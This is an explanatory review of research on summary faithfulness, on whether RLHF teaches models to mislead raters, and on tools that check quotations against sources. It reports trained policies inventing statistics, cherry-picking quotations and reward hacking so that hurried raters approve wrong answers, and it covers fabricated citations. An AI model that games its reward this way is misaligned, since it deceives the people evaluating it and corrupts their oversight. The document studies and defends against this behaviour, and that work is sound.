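Raters usually give one verdict on a whole summary. Suppose a model summarises Okoro's ferry memo like this:

> The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March. Tickets were free in the first week. Ticket income covered the cost of fuel.

The summary's first two sentences are true and the third is false. If each true sentence scores 1 and each false sentence scores 0, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0. A rater who goes by overall impression is closer to the mean, 0.67, and may well call the summary faithful.

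The standard datasets do not directly show whether people judge a summary by its worst sentence or by the average of its sentences, because most of them record only the verdict on the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five LLM judges score every sentence in four such datasets, then compared the human verdicts with the minimum and the mean of those scores. The human verdicts correlated better with the mean for all five judges in two datasets, and for three of the five judges in the other two.

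A noisy judge could make the strict rule fit badly even if people had followed it exactly, so that explanation has to be excluded first. The minimum is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one true sentence in ten, it will flag something in 27% of perfectly faithful three-sentence summaries and in 57% of eight-sentence ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that people who followed the strict rule would still agree better with the minimum as long as the judge's error rate stayed below a threshold, which is 17.5% for one dataset, 32.2% for another, and 50% for the remaining two. An annotator checked 492 sentences by hand, and every judge's error rate was below the threshold for each dataset. The highest error rate was 28.6%.

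HaluEval, one of the two datasets with a clear-cut result, should probably not count as evidence about people. It supplies 20,000 of the roughly 22,000 summaries. Zhang and colleagues treat its labels as human, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator. That leaves one dataset with a consistent result, AggreFact-Other, and two with mixed results. The mixed results don't rule out lenient rating, because in a simulation of one of those datasets, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 even when 60% of the verdicts followed a lenient rule.

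Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They selected summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These were 40% of the summaries called faithful in AggreFact-Other, and 2% and 7% in the two mixed datasets. An annotator then compared a sample of the flagged sentences with the sources. Excluding HaluEval, 37 of 51 were unfaithful, so people had wrongly approved the summaries containing them.

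Raters who show "averaging bias" may never have checked the bad sentence, though the name suggests that they saw it and forgave it. A rater who checked one random sentence properly and gave the whole summary the same verdict would approve the ferry summary two times in three, which is the mean of its sentence scores. Over many summaries, verdicts from such spot checks would also follow the mean, without any leniency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tired or overloaded raters fall back on a general impression, but their data cannot separate that from spot-checking.

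Developers need to distinguish raters who forgive small errors from raters who have no time to look for them, because the remedies differ. A clearer instruction could correct the forgiving raters, but it would not give the others time to check. The distinction matters much less for the policy in training, because in both cases an invented sentence reduces the reward less when more true sentences surround it.

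### More time, more expertise, smaller questions

None of these studies varied only the raters' time. The closest evidence is from QuALITY, where unhurried readers could answer most of the questions that hurried annotators had got wrong. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were chosen, since they were selected because the annotators failed them. Extra time helps people who use it to find the relevant passage. Search Arena's voters had no time limit for reading a link, but they also had no particular reason to spend long on it. Removing a limit, such as the three minutes that Wen and colleagues set for their raters, might therefore achieve little unless raters have a reason to keep reading.

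Expertise makes raters more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues gave 400 comparisons to a second researcher with a similar background, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who repeated their own comparisons at least two weeks later agreed with themselves 94% of the time. In the open phase of the project, when anybody could vote, the organisers reviewed 133 votes and judged 12 wrong. These are good figures for such a subjective task, but agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since two specialists who both trust a familiar-looking citation will agree about it even if it is fabricated.

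Knowledge can also cause wrong approvals. The golf fan fills in the missing step about the green jacket and happens to be right. But an oncologist who reads a statement about a drug that she knows is true may not notice that the paper never makes it, and may approve a summary that misreports the paper.

Asking raters about one sentence at a time should reduce wrong approvals, because they can no longer skip the sentence that matters, but it does not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences, this time breaking each sentence into smaller claims. For every judge and both datasets, the human labels again correlated better with the mean of the claim scores than with the minimum. Some sentences that people had labelled faithful contained a part that the source did not support.

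Smaller questions also create more chances for wrong rejections. Suppose a rater misses the evidence for one true sentence in 20 and marks it as unsupported. If the strict rule then decides the verdict, an entirely true ten-sentence summary will be rejected 40% of the time. Ding and colleagues guarded against this by not letting annotators call a sentence unfaithful just because they couldn't find support for it. The annotator had to supply evidence from the document and explain the reasoning, which a second annotator then reviewed.

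## Whether training makes models invent more convincing evidence

Votes on finished answers show which answers people approve of. To find out what a model learns from that approval, researchers have to train it on approval and have people judge its answers before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this with questions from QuALITY. Other researchers have since found serious problems in how the study trained its models, though not in how it collected its human ratings.

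### The same wrong answer with a better argument

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 531 examples to choose an answer and argue for it. They reduced QuALITY's four options per question to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning in two separate runs, each with its own reward model.

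- The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people judging arguments about QuALITY texts, which came from earlier experiments on debate. Those people had no time limit.
- The general reward model learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.

The researchers hired 45 freelancers to rate answers and dropped ten after a practice round, mainly for low accuracy or for simply agreeing with the model. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They judged answers to 250 questions. For each question, a rater had three minutes to judge a model's answer, and could see both answer options, the model's argument and the source text. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an answer came from before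 or after training, and none of them saw the same question twice.

| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |
| Human approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points |
| Wrong verdicts by raters | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The false positive rate is the most informative of these measures. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on the about 100 questions that the starting model and the trained policy both got wrong. Each question had two options, so both chose the same wrong one and their answers differed only in the argument. If raters gave one verdict per question and policy, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a rise of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

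Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the raters' additional mistakes. They used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. With the trained policy, 71% of raters made more mistakes in the task-specific run, and 76% did in the general run. Raters also more often said with 100% confidence that a wrong answer was correct.

Raters were struggling even before training. With the text in front of them, they gave the wrong verdict more than 40% of the time, when tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. After task-specific training they did worse than a coin. (A verdict of "not sure" counted as a rejection, so some of these mistakes are right answers that raters merely declined to approve.)

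Approval increased less than the rise in false positives would suggest. If about half of a policy's answers are wrong and raters accept wrong answers 24 points more often, approval should rise by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6.0 or 9.4. Raters may have accepted fewer right answers after training, or the questions that both models got wrong may be unrepresentative. The 24-point rise is therefore good evidence that the arguments became more persuasive, but a poor estimate of how much the training would affect approval in general.

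A parallel experiment with computer programs found a similar rise in the false positive rate, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

### Invented evidence before and after training

Wen and colleagues' starting model already invented evidence, and they do not claim that training taught it to do so. According to the raters' comments, the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, while the trained model's were more convincing and seemed to support its answer. The paper gives examples but does not count fabricated quotations before or after training, so it cannot show whether invention became more common.

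In one example, about the effect of redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model argued this in general terms, while the trained policy presented two passages marked as quotations and full of figures. According to these, open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one, and a 2008 estimate put Australia's gain at $25.8 million a year. A rater commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

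Even if every figure were real, none would show that publishers end up with more money. Wen and colleagues classify the example as fabricated statistics but don't say which parts are missing from the source. The first block may well be genuine, since it closely matches a passage in Peter Suber's 2012 book *Open Access*.

A second example shows cherry-picking. The question is whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but both models chose the alien race. The starting model quoted a character insisting that everybody is happy, and a rater pointed out that this did not support the answer. The trained policy chose a quotation that mentions the stars and argued that the Belphins come from another solar system. The rater wrote that this argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct."

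The trained policy's arguments also improved in ways unrelated to evidence. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained policy stuck to one side, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. These changes probably explain some of the rise in false positives, but the study does not separate their effect from that of the evidence.

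As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model with true correctness, R\*, as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, but approval and the false positive rate rose much less than with the two reward models, if at all. Raters often chose "not sure" because the explanations were unconvincing. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't make arguments persuasive.

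But the control changes two things at once, because R\* is always accurate and also ignores the argument, so the policy gained nothing by arguing well. A better control would use a judge who knows the text and also scores the argument. That would show whether a policy still learns to mislead when the judge rewards persuasive writing but not false evidence.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

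Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the models were trained without most of the source text. When scoring answers, each of the two reward models received only the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument. Without the text, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the text, but it also omits the text from the policy's inputs, even though the code supplied part of it there. A reader could therefore easily take the omission for shorthand.

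The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each text, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to compare the full and shortened versions. In about 86–88% of cases, it found that the shortened version no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

This left very little room for correctness to improve. If 12% of the questions are answerable, a policy that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest will score

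$$0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

The finding that approval rose without correctness is much less surprising once we know that correctness could hardly rise. (It did rise in the control with R\*, but 56% would leave room for a small gain over guessing.)

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They also noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers, so training had improved the arguments for an option that hardly depended on the question. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

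They then made three changes:

1. The policy and the reward model both received the full text.
2. Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which cannot process more than 4,096 tokens at once.
3. The policy reasoned before giving its answer, and both models got new prompts.

With the full text available, the policy learned to answer correctly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original study accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. The training curves in the appendix instead show accuracy rising from 36% to 70% with the full text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

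The new prompts include a warning to the policy that a checker will compare its quotations with the text, and an instruction to the reward model not to trust any that don't match. If the corrected policy invented fewer quotations, the reason could be these prompts rather than its access to the text, but nobody counted false quotations in either version.

### What the critique leaves open

One of Chandna and colleagues' own runs contradicts the claim in their summary that the original reward hacking is "entirely due" to the missing text. In that run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but restored the original restrictions, so the reward model again received no text and the policy received only the beginning. The reward hacking did not return, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The older model or the older prompts must therefore also have played a part. The researchers did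 not test which, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

The result also depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. Wen and colleagues were worried more broadly about approval rising without a matching gain in correctness. If the reward rose in this further run while accuracy stayed near chance, the arguments may still have become more convincing.

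Only human raters could settle whether training makes models invent more convincing evidence, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also reran only the version with the general reward model. They expect the task-specific version to have the same flaw, which is reasonable, since its reward model was not given the texts even when it was trained on people's judgments.

The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was deliberate. They argue that real raters cannot check a long text for every answer, so a reward model that is not given the text imitates them realistically. They add that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They also stand by the word "unintended", because they did nothing to cause deception on purpose.

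This defence is much better for the reward model than for the policy. Raters who don't read the source are a real problem, and a reward model that never sees it is a fair, if extreme, way to study the problem. Chandna and colleagues object that in the debate experiments, people without the full text had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Withholding the text from the policy is harder to justify, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about contracts will normally give it the contract. Shortening the text here also removed most of the real evidence that the policy could have quoted, although shortening may be common.

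### Who had the source during training

The two sides are partly arguing about different conditions. In the table below, "judge" means the source of the training reward, which was a reward model in all of these runs.

| Who had the full source during training | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy nor judge | Wen and colleagues, and the rerun of their code | Reward rose, accuracy did not |
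| Neither, with a newer model and new prompts | Chandna and colleagues, further run | Accuracy near chance, but no fall in accuracy as the reward rose |
| Both | Chandna and colleagues, corrected run | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Judge only | None | Unknown |
| Policy only | None | Unknown |

Neither study tested the case where only the policy has the source, which is the most important one in practice because a current model can process a whole contract that its rater has no time to read. Such a policy can find real evidence, and quoting it may often be the easiest way to sound convincing. But a judge without the source would still reward invention whenever the text offers nothing convincing. Our guess is that there would be less fabrication than in the original study and more cherry-picking, since the policy has the whole text to pick from.

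If only the judge has the source, inventing quotations is risky because the judge can look them up. The policy also cannot answer well without the source, so its best option would be to respond that it lacks the information, provided the judge rewards this.

The human ratings in Wen and colleagues' study do not fit any of these conditions, because they were not used in training. Those raters had the text for three minutes and still accepted 65% to 70% of the selected wrong answers from the trained policies. This result is still good evidence that a policy can write arguments that mislead hurried raters, even though the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such a policy.

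### References recalled from memory

Researchers can also study ordinary training by comparing versions of already released models from successive training stages. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, did this for references to papers and court cases. The models had to answer from memory, without documents, so the study tests whether a cited work exists, not whether a quotation appears in a text the model could read. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

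The 900 questions cover US federal court decisions, academic research and medicine, with 100 questions of each of the following kinds per field:

- Known-real questions ask for well-known works.
- Obscure-but-real questions ask for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to remember them.
- Unanswerable questions ask for works that do not exist, so any citation offered as the answer is false.

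Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular points in its training. The checkpoints came from three model families with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family supplied a base model that had only been pretrained, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a version after direct preference optimisation, and the final release. With four versions of the prompt, this gave 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed most of the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was false.

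The estimated share of fabricated answers to obscure-but-real questions rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. After Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Much of this increase comes from the models citing more often. Only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases. An answer without citations cannot contain a false one, so the base models' low rate of false citations doesn't mean that they cited more accurately. The study does not report what share of each checkpoint's citations were false, which would show whether citations became less accurate.

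About four-fifths of the rise, measured on a logarithmic scale, also came before the stage that uses preferences. Compared with the base model, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. They were 17 times as high after preference optimisation, with no further increase in the final release. Raters could still have had an indirect influence if developers chose examples that people tend to like, but the study gives little support to the idea that raters' approval was the main cause.

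### Asking for citations

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers that were fabricated rose from 34.2% to 73.7% for models with any training after pretraining. For base models, it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing.

A longer answer has room for more citations, so another prompt called for a thorough answer without mentioning sources. The trained models then fabricated in about 45% of answers, 28 percentage points less often than when the prompt called for citations. Length therefore explains only part of the effect.

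Instruction-following could explain the rest. A model that has learned to follow instructions but cannot look anything up will produce two references because the user asked for two, and it could do this even if no rater had ever rewarded an invented one. Naboulsi accepts that the experiment cannot rule this out.

Base and trained models also did not differ consistently. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added checkpoints, behaved like a trained model, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain why.

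A fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Across all twelve checkpoints, 31.9% of answers under this prompt included at least one citation, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt. The models could evidently leave citations out, at least when the prompt made that acceptable.

### A failed prediction and a simple judge

Before the study, Naboulsi predicted that if reward drives invention, training should increase it most for obscure-but-real questions. These questions have a correct reference that the model probably can't recall, so the incentive to invent one should be greatest. The prediction failed. With twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication on these questions rose only 1.09 times as fast per training stage as on known-real questions (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21, which includes no difference). With fifteen, the ratio was 0.93,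 slightly in the opposite direction. The larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size by the usual standard, so the result is reasonable evidence against the prediction.

It is weaker evidence against the incentive itself. An invented reference looks the same to a rater who opens no sources, whether or not a real one exists. Such a rater would reward invented references as much on unanswerable questions as on obscure ones. There is therefore no obvious reason why training on these ratings would teach a policy to invent them mainly on obscure questions.

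Naboulsi also built a judge that uses only four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the venues look. Naboulsi trained it on answers from two of the model families and tested it on the third, where it favored the final release's answer over the base model's 85.8% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference almost disappeared, at 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. So the judge's preference depended mainly on the number of citations and little on how scholarly they looked.

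That shows a careless judge could reward the trained models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that real raters do. The judge appears to have learned to recognise answers from trained models rather than answers people preferred. The votes on Search Arena and SciArena are better evidence of what people prefer.

The exact rates in this study are uncertain because the automatic checks made many mistakes. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checks missed about 22% of the fabricated ones, and about 22% of those they flagged were not fabricated. Partway through the study, the LLM judge also began to call citations fabricated more readily. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between base and trained models.

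### Signals inside the model

Both studies also looked for signs of false output using a probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while processing text. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that detects almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code is doing so, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model they had trained themselves.

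Naboulsi found a similar failure in the 8-billion-parameter model. A probe that could tell true statements from false ones did no better than chance at telling real citations from invented ones. Given one real and one invented citation, a probe trained on citations would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. The model's activity therefore differs between the two, which might eventually help with detection. This does not show that the model "knows" a citation is fake, and Naboulsi explicitly avoids that conclusion.

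Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training and checking whether invention changes as a result. Wang and colleagues changed the reward, but their experiment had no source documents or human raters. Researchers would need to run the same test with quotations, giving the whole document to the policy but not to the judge.

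## Checking that a quotation is in the document

A program can search the document for the quoted words and quickly expose an invented quotation, without anyone having to read the document. A strict comparison rejects some faithful quotations, but loosening it lets some misleading ones through.

### A simple matcher

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used such a test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In their experiments, two language models argued for opposite answers to a QuALITY question, and a judge, either a person or another model, read the arguments but not the story. The quote matcher has four steps.

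1. **Extract.** The debating models put each quotation between tags, and the program collects the text inside them.
2. **Normalise.** The program converts both the quotation and the story to lower case and strips out the punctuation.
3. **Search.** It looks for the normalised quotation as one unbroken string in the normalised story.
4. **Label.** It marks the quotation as verified if the string is there and as unverified if it isn't. The judge sees these labels, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

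Normalisation prevents trivial mismatches, such as a capital letter at the start of a quotation or curly quotation marks in place of straight ones. Okoro's ferry memo looks like this after step 2:

> the ferry carried 4100 passengers in march the most in any month since 2019 most of them travelled in the first week when tickets were free ticket income for the month did not cover fuel captain reyes told the council i would not run this boat in winter the council votes in june

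Here is what the matcher does with four quotations from the memo.

| Quotation | What the model did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Ticket income for the month did not cover fuel." | Copied a sentence | Verified |
| "Ticket income for the month did not cover wages." | Changed one word | Unverified |
| "I would run this boat in winter." | Dropped "not" | Unverified |
| "The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March, when tickets were free." | Joined two real fragments | Unverified |

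All four labels are right. The joined sentence is false, even though the memo contains both halves, because tickets were free only in the first week. But the matcher also rejects harmless changes. "Ticket income for the month didn't cover fuel" fails because "didnt" doesn't match "did not".

### Misquotations that pass

The biggest gap is in step 1, because the program checks only tagged quotations. If a model leaves out the tags and puts an invented sentence in ordinary quotation marks, the judge sees it without a label. A judge who follows the instructions should give it no weight, but Khan and colleagues found that LLM judges sometimes believed even quotations labeled "unverified". Debaters also had instructions to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotations, but when a model simply answers a rater, there is no opponent to do this.

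Searching for quotation marks as well as tags would catch most of the quotations that a search for tags alone misses. It would also produce false alarms, because people put quotation marks around ironic words, titles and phrases from the question.

Some misleading quotations pass even with the tags in place. Suppose an answer says that Captain Reyes would "run this boat in winter". The matcher verifies those five words because they are in the memo, but the answer leaves out the "not" just before them. The matcher can't catch this because the quotation is accurate and the error is in the sentence around it. Showing the rater the whole source sentence next to the quotation would reveal the error.

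Two other errors come from the string search and are easy to fix. If a document says it is "illegal to sail in winter", a plain search will find "legal to sail in winter" inside it, unless the program requires matches to start and end at word boundaries. If the program deletes all punctuation, "1.5 million" and "15 million" both become "15 million", so it should keep the punctuation inside numbers.

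### Tiered matching

Lawyers often leave out part of a provision when they quote it. A statute may define a term in a list, and someone who needs only item (b) will quote the opening words and then (b). Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, encountered this while building a dataset of 1,915 legal questions and answers about Canadian federal statutes. They had told the model that wrote the answers to quote character for character, without ellipses, but it often joined non-adjacent pieces of a provision. A plain string search would have classed these legally valid quotations as fabricated.

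Their program therefore sorts quotations into six tiers.

| Tier | Requirement | Example from the ferry memo |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to a stretch of the source | "Ticket income for the month did not cover fuel." |
| Normalised | Identical after evening out spaces and removing bold or italic marks | The same sentence with "not" in bold |
| Cleaned | Identical after also removing quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | "The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March." (The memo has a comma after "March".) |
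| Assembled | Every fragment occurs in the source, but not next to each other | "The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March … Ticket income for the month did not cover fuel." |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments occur | "The council votes in June … on whether to sell the ferry." |
| Unsupported | None of the above | "The service has already paid for itself." |

Xu and colleagues removed every question with a quotation in the bottom two tiers. Their program is stricter in some ways than the one in the debate experiments, because it keeps capital letters and the punctuation inside a quotation.

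Leniency becomes risky in the assembled tier, which requires only that each fragment of a quotation occur somewhere in the source. This tier accepts the example in the table, an honest abridgement that the simpler matcher would reject. But it would also accept "I would … run this boat in winter", which joins two real fragments and reverses what the captain said. A program could even split a sentence into single words and "find" almost anything.

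A minimum length for fragments helps only a little. A four-word minimum would exclude "I would", but it would still admit "The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March … when tickets were free." It would also reject legitimate legal quotations, because the opening words of a definition may be as short as "non-Canadian means". It is probably better to show raters the omitted words, which a program can print automatically once it has located both fragments. A rater could then see without further help that the quotation left out a word such as "not".

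Another lenient approach is to accept any quotation that is similar enough to the source. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two passages share by the number of different words in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The memo's sentence about ticket income has nine different words. Dropping "not" leaves eight of them, for a similarity of 8/9.

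| Version of the sentence | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| "Fuel did not cover ticket income for the month." | 1.00 |
| "Ticket income for the month did cover fuel." | 0.89 |
| "Ticket income for the month did not cover wages." | 0.80 |
| "Ticket income for the month didn't cover fuel." | 0.70 |

The only version that keeps the meaning has the lowest word-overlap score, so no threshold could accept it and reject the other three. Word overlap is therefore a poor test of whether a quotation is faithful. It is more useful for finding the passage that a model probably based the quotation on.

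### Making false quotations impossible

Developers can also prevent false quotations with constrained decoding. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the model cannot produce them. Inside a quotation, only tokens that continue the source are permitted. For example, after "Ticket income for the month did", the model can produce "not", the next word in the source, but cannot skip to "cover".

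Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, built a system of this kind called FullCite. After every claim, the model must name a document and quote 20 to 512 characters from it. A finite-state automaton, a program that moves between a fixed set of states, controls what the model may write next.

- In the claim state, the model writes its own words.
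- In the document state, it can only give a document's identifier in the required format.
- In the snippet state, it can only write text that occurs in the document.

If the model fails to complete the structure, it starts over, up to three times. Each retry adds 0.5 to the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If all the retries fail, the system discards the output.

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The simplest was to ask for verbatim quotations in the prompt. Models prompted this way often produced snippets that were only a few words off, so the other alternative was to let the model write freely and repair its quotations afterwards. The repair finds the most similar passage in the document that the model named and substitutes it if the Jaccard similarity is at least 0.7. If a model dropped the "not" from the ticket sentence, the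 repair would restore the original sentence beneath a claim that it contradicts, and an attentive rater could notice the contradiction.

The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the quoted text overlaps with the passages marked as evidence in each dataset.

| Dataset and model | Prompt only | Constrained | Repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ASQA), Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
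| General questions (ASQA), Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ), Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ), Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA), Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA), Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Repair did at least slightly better than the constraint every time, and both beat prompting in five of the six comparisons. Yeginbergen and colleagues think the constraint may be too strict, because the entire answer is lost if its structure fails once. Another possible reason is that the constraint commits a model to a passage very early. If the first few words of a quotation match the wrong sentence, the model has to keep copying that sentence.

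These scores measure how often models quoted the right passage, not how often the prompted quotations were inexact. Every constrained snippet came from the document, but that did not guarantee it was the right passage, and the scores for biomedical questions stayed around 20.

### Copying the whole document

Two papers from October 2026 report failure rates with and without constraints on how the model copies text. In Štulc and Drchal (2026), *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, the model copies the whole input and puts tags around the relevant passages, such as the one that answers a question. At each step it can only continue copying or write part of a tag, and it cannot stop until it has copied everything.

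The program finds the permitted tokens quickly by storing the model's vocabulary in a trie, a tree in which tokens that start with the same bytes share a branch. It follows the remaining text down the tree and collects every token on the way. A finite-state machine determines where tags may open and close. Because the program tracks its place in the input, each tagged passage has a known position, even when the same words occur twice. A rater could use that position to jump straight to the surrounding text.

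The constraint failed in 56 of 255,312 runs, or 0.022%. In each of these, a model that reasons before answering used up its token budget or never finished its reasoning. In the configurations that Štulc and Drchal tested with every method, 34.6% of outputs differed from the input without the constraint, compared with 0.01% with it. One wrong character anywhere in the copied text counted as a failure, so the 34.6% is not a rate of misquotation.

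Constraining only the format did not prevent fabricated text. When the models listed passages without a required format, 8.5% of the passages contained text that was not in the input. When the list had to be valid JSON, a standard data format, the rate was 9.2%. A fixed grammar that requires quotation marks still can't require the words between them to come from a particular document.

The method needs access to the model's logits, so it does not work through a chat service that returns only text. It also makes the model reproduce the whole document, which for a typical QuALITY text means writing more than 5,000 tokens to quote a single sentence. On legal questions, models without reasoning produced 3.6 times as many tokens with this method as when they just listed the passages.

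### Encouraging a model to keep copying

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, take a softer approach with CopyGen, an add-on for existing models. When at least the last five tokens of the output match the source, a small trained network decides whether the model is copying. If so, another proposes how many more tokens to copy. CopyGen then checks the proposal token by token, using the margin between the next source token's logit and that of its strongest rival:

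$$\Delta = o[\text{source token}] - \max_{v \neq \text{source token}} o[v]$$

A third network adds a correction to the margin, positive where the model seems likely to slip and negative where the quotation should end. CopyGen accepts tokens until the corrected margin falls to zero or below. In one example, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" because the margin had dipped just below zero, and the correction restored the capital letter. (A matcher that converts everything to lower case would have missed this error.)

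CopyGen raised the overall share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3% when three small open models copied contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, computer code and random keys. The share rose most for random keys, from 54.5% to 88.4%, but only from 13.7% to 23.6% for contract clauses. CopyGen does not guarantee an exact copy, because the model can still depart from the source when its score for another token outweighs the correction.

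### How often models misquote

The table below shows failure rates for models that had the source in front of them and no constraint on their wording.

| What the model quoted | Model | Failure rate | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44% | Any difference from the expected text, including a wrong start or end |
| Passages from scientific articles | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | The same |
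| Canadian statutes | Two versions of Qwen3-4B | 20–21% | No trace in the statute, even in fragments |
| Passages in six varied datasets | Open models from three families | 8.5% | Accompanying text not in the input |

The 44% is almost certainly higher than the true rate of misquotation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, copied 99% of the random keys exactly, even though a random key has no meaning that could help a model copy it. It probably had trouble with contracts because it had to choose where a clause starts and ends or follow the required output format. The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. The three small models copied between 6% and 19% of the contract clauses exactly before training on examples of the task, and between 90% and 99% afterward.

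The rate for statutes may also be too high. Xu and colleagues searched the statute for every quoted phrase in the answers, so a phrase quoted from the question would count as untraceable. For the version of the model they fine-tuned on their dataset, strict matching would have failed 31% of quotations, but tiered matching traced about a third of those to the statute.

The average rate was 8.5%, but it was 22.4% for legal questions, which came with longer passages. That is worrying for anyone who wants to use these models on contracts. None of these studies tested the largest closed models, which may well quote more accurately.

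Removing the source makes a far bigger difference. Without the statute, 97% of the original Qwen model's quotations were untraceable, as were 83% of the fine-tuned version's. Fine-tuning had also made the model quote much more often. With the statute, the fine-tuned version produced 344 quotations over the 195 questions, compared with the original's 57, and without the statute it still produced 273. Like the models in Naboulsi's study of references, it had learned to include citations in its answers and kept doing so when it had nothing to cite.

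The debate experiments, which used models from 2023, suggest that labels showing which quotations are verified can reduce the number of invented ones. GPT-4-Turbo quoted mostly real text, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more. Khan and colleagues also had the models write several versions of an argument and kept the one that another model found most persuasive. That model saw the labels but not the story. The selected arguments contained more verified quotations on average.

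### What a match proves

A match proves that the quoted words occur in the source, but this means less for shorter quotations, since a phrase like "in March" appears in many documents. A failed match doesn't prove that the model invented the quotation. The model may have used another edition, or the program may have searched a badly scanned copy.

Even a long quotation that matches the document exactly can be misattributed or cherry-picked, as in the earlier examples from the ferry memo. Khan and colleagues had human judges question a single model that argued for one answer. In 74% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a model defending the wrong answer. Often the model had picked real passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have refuted it.

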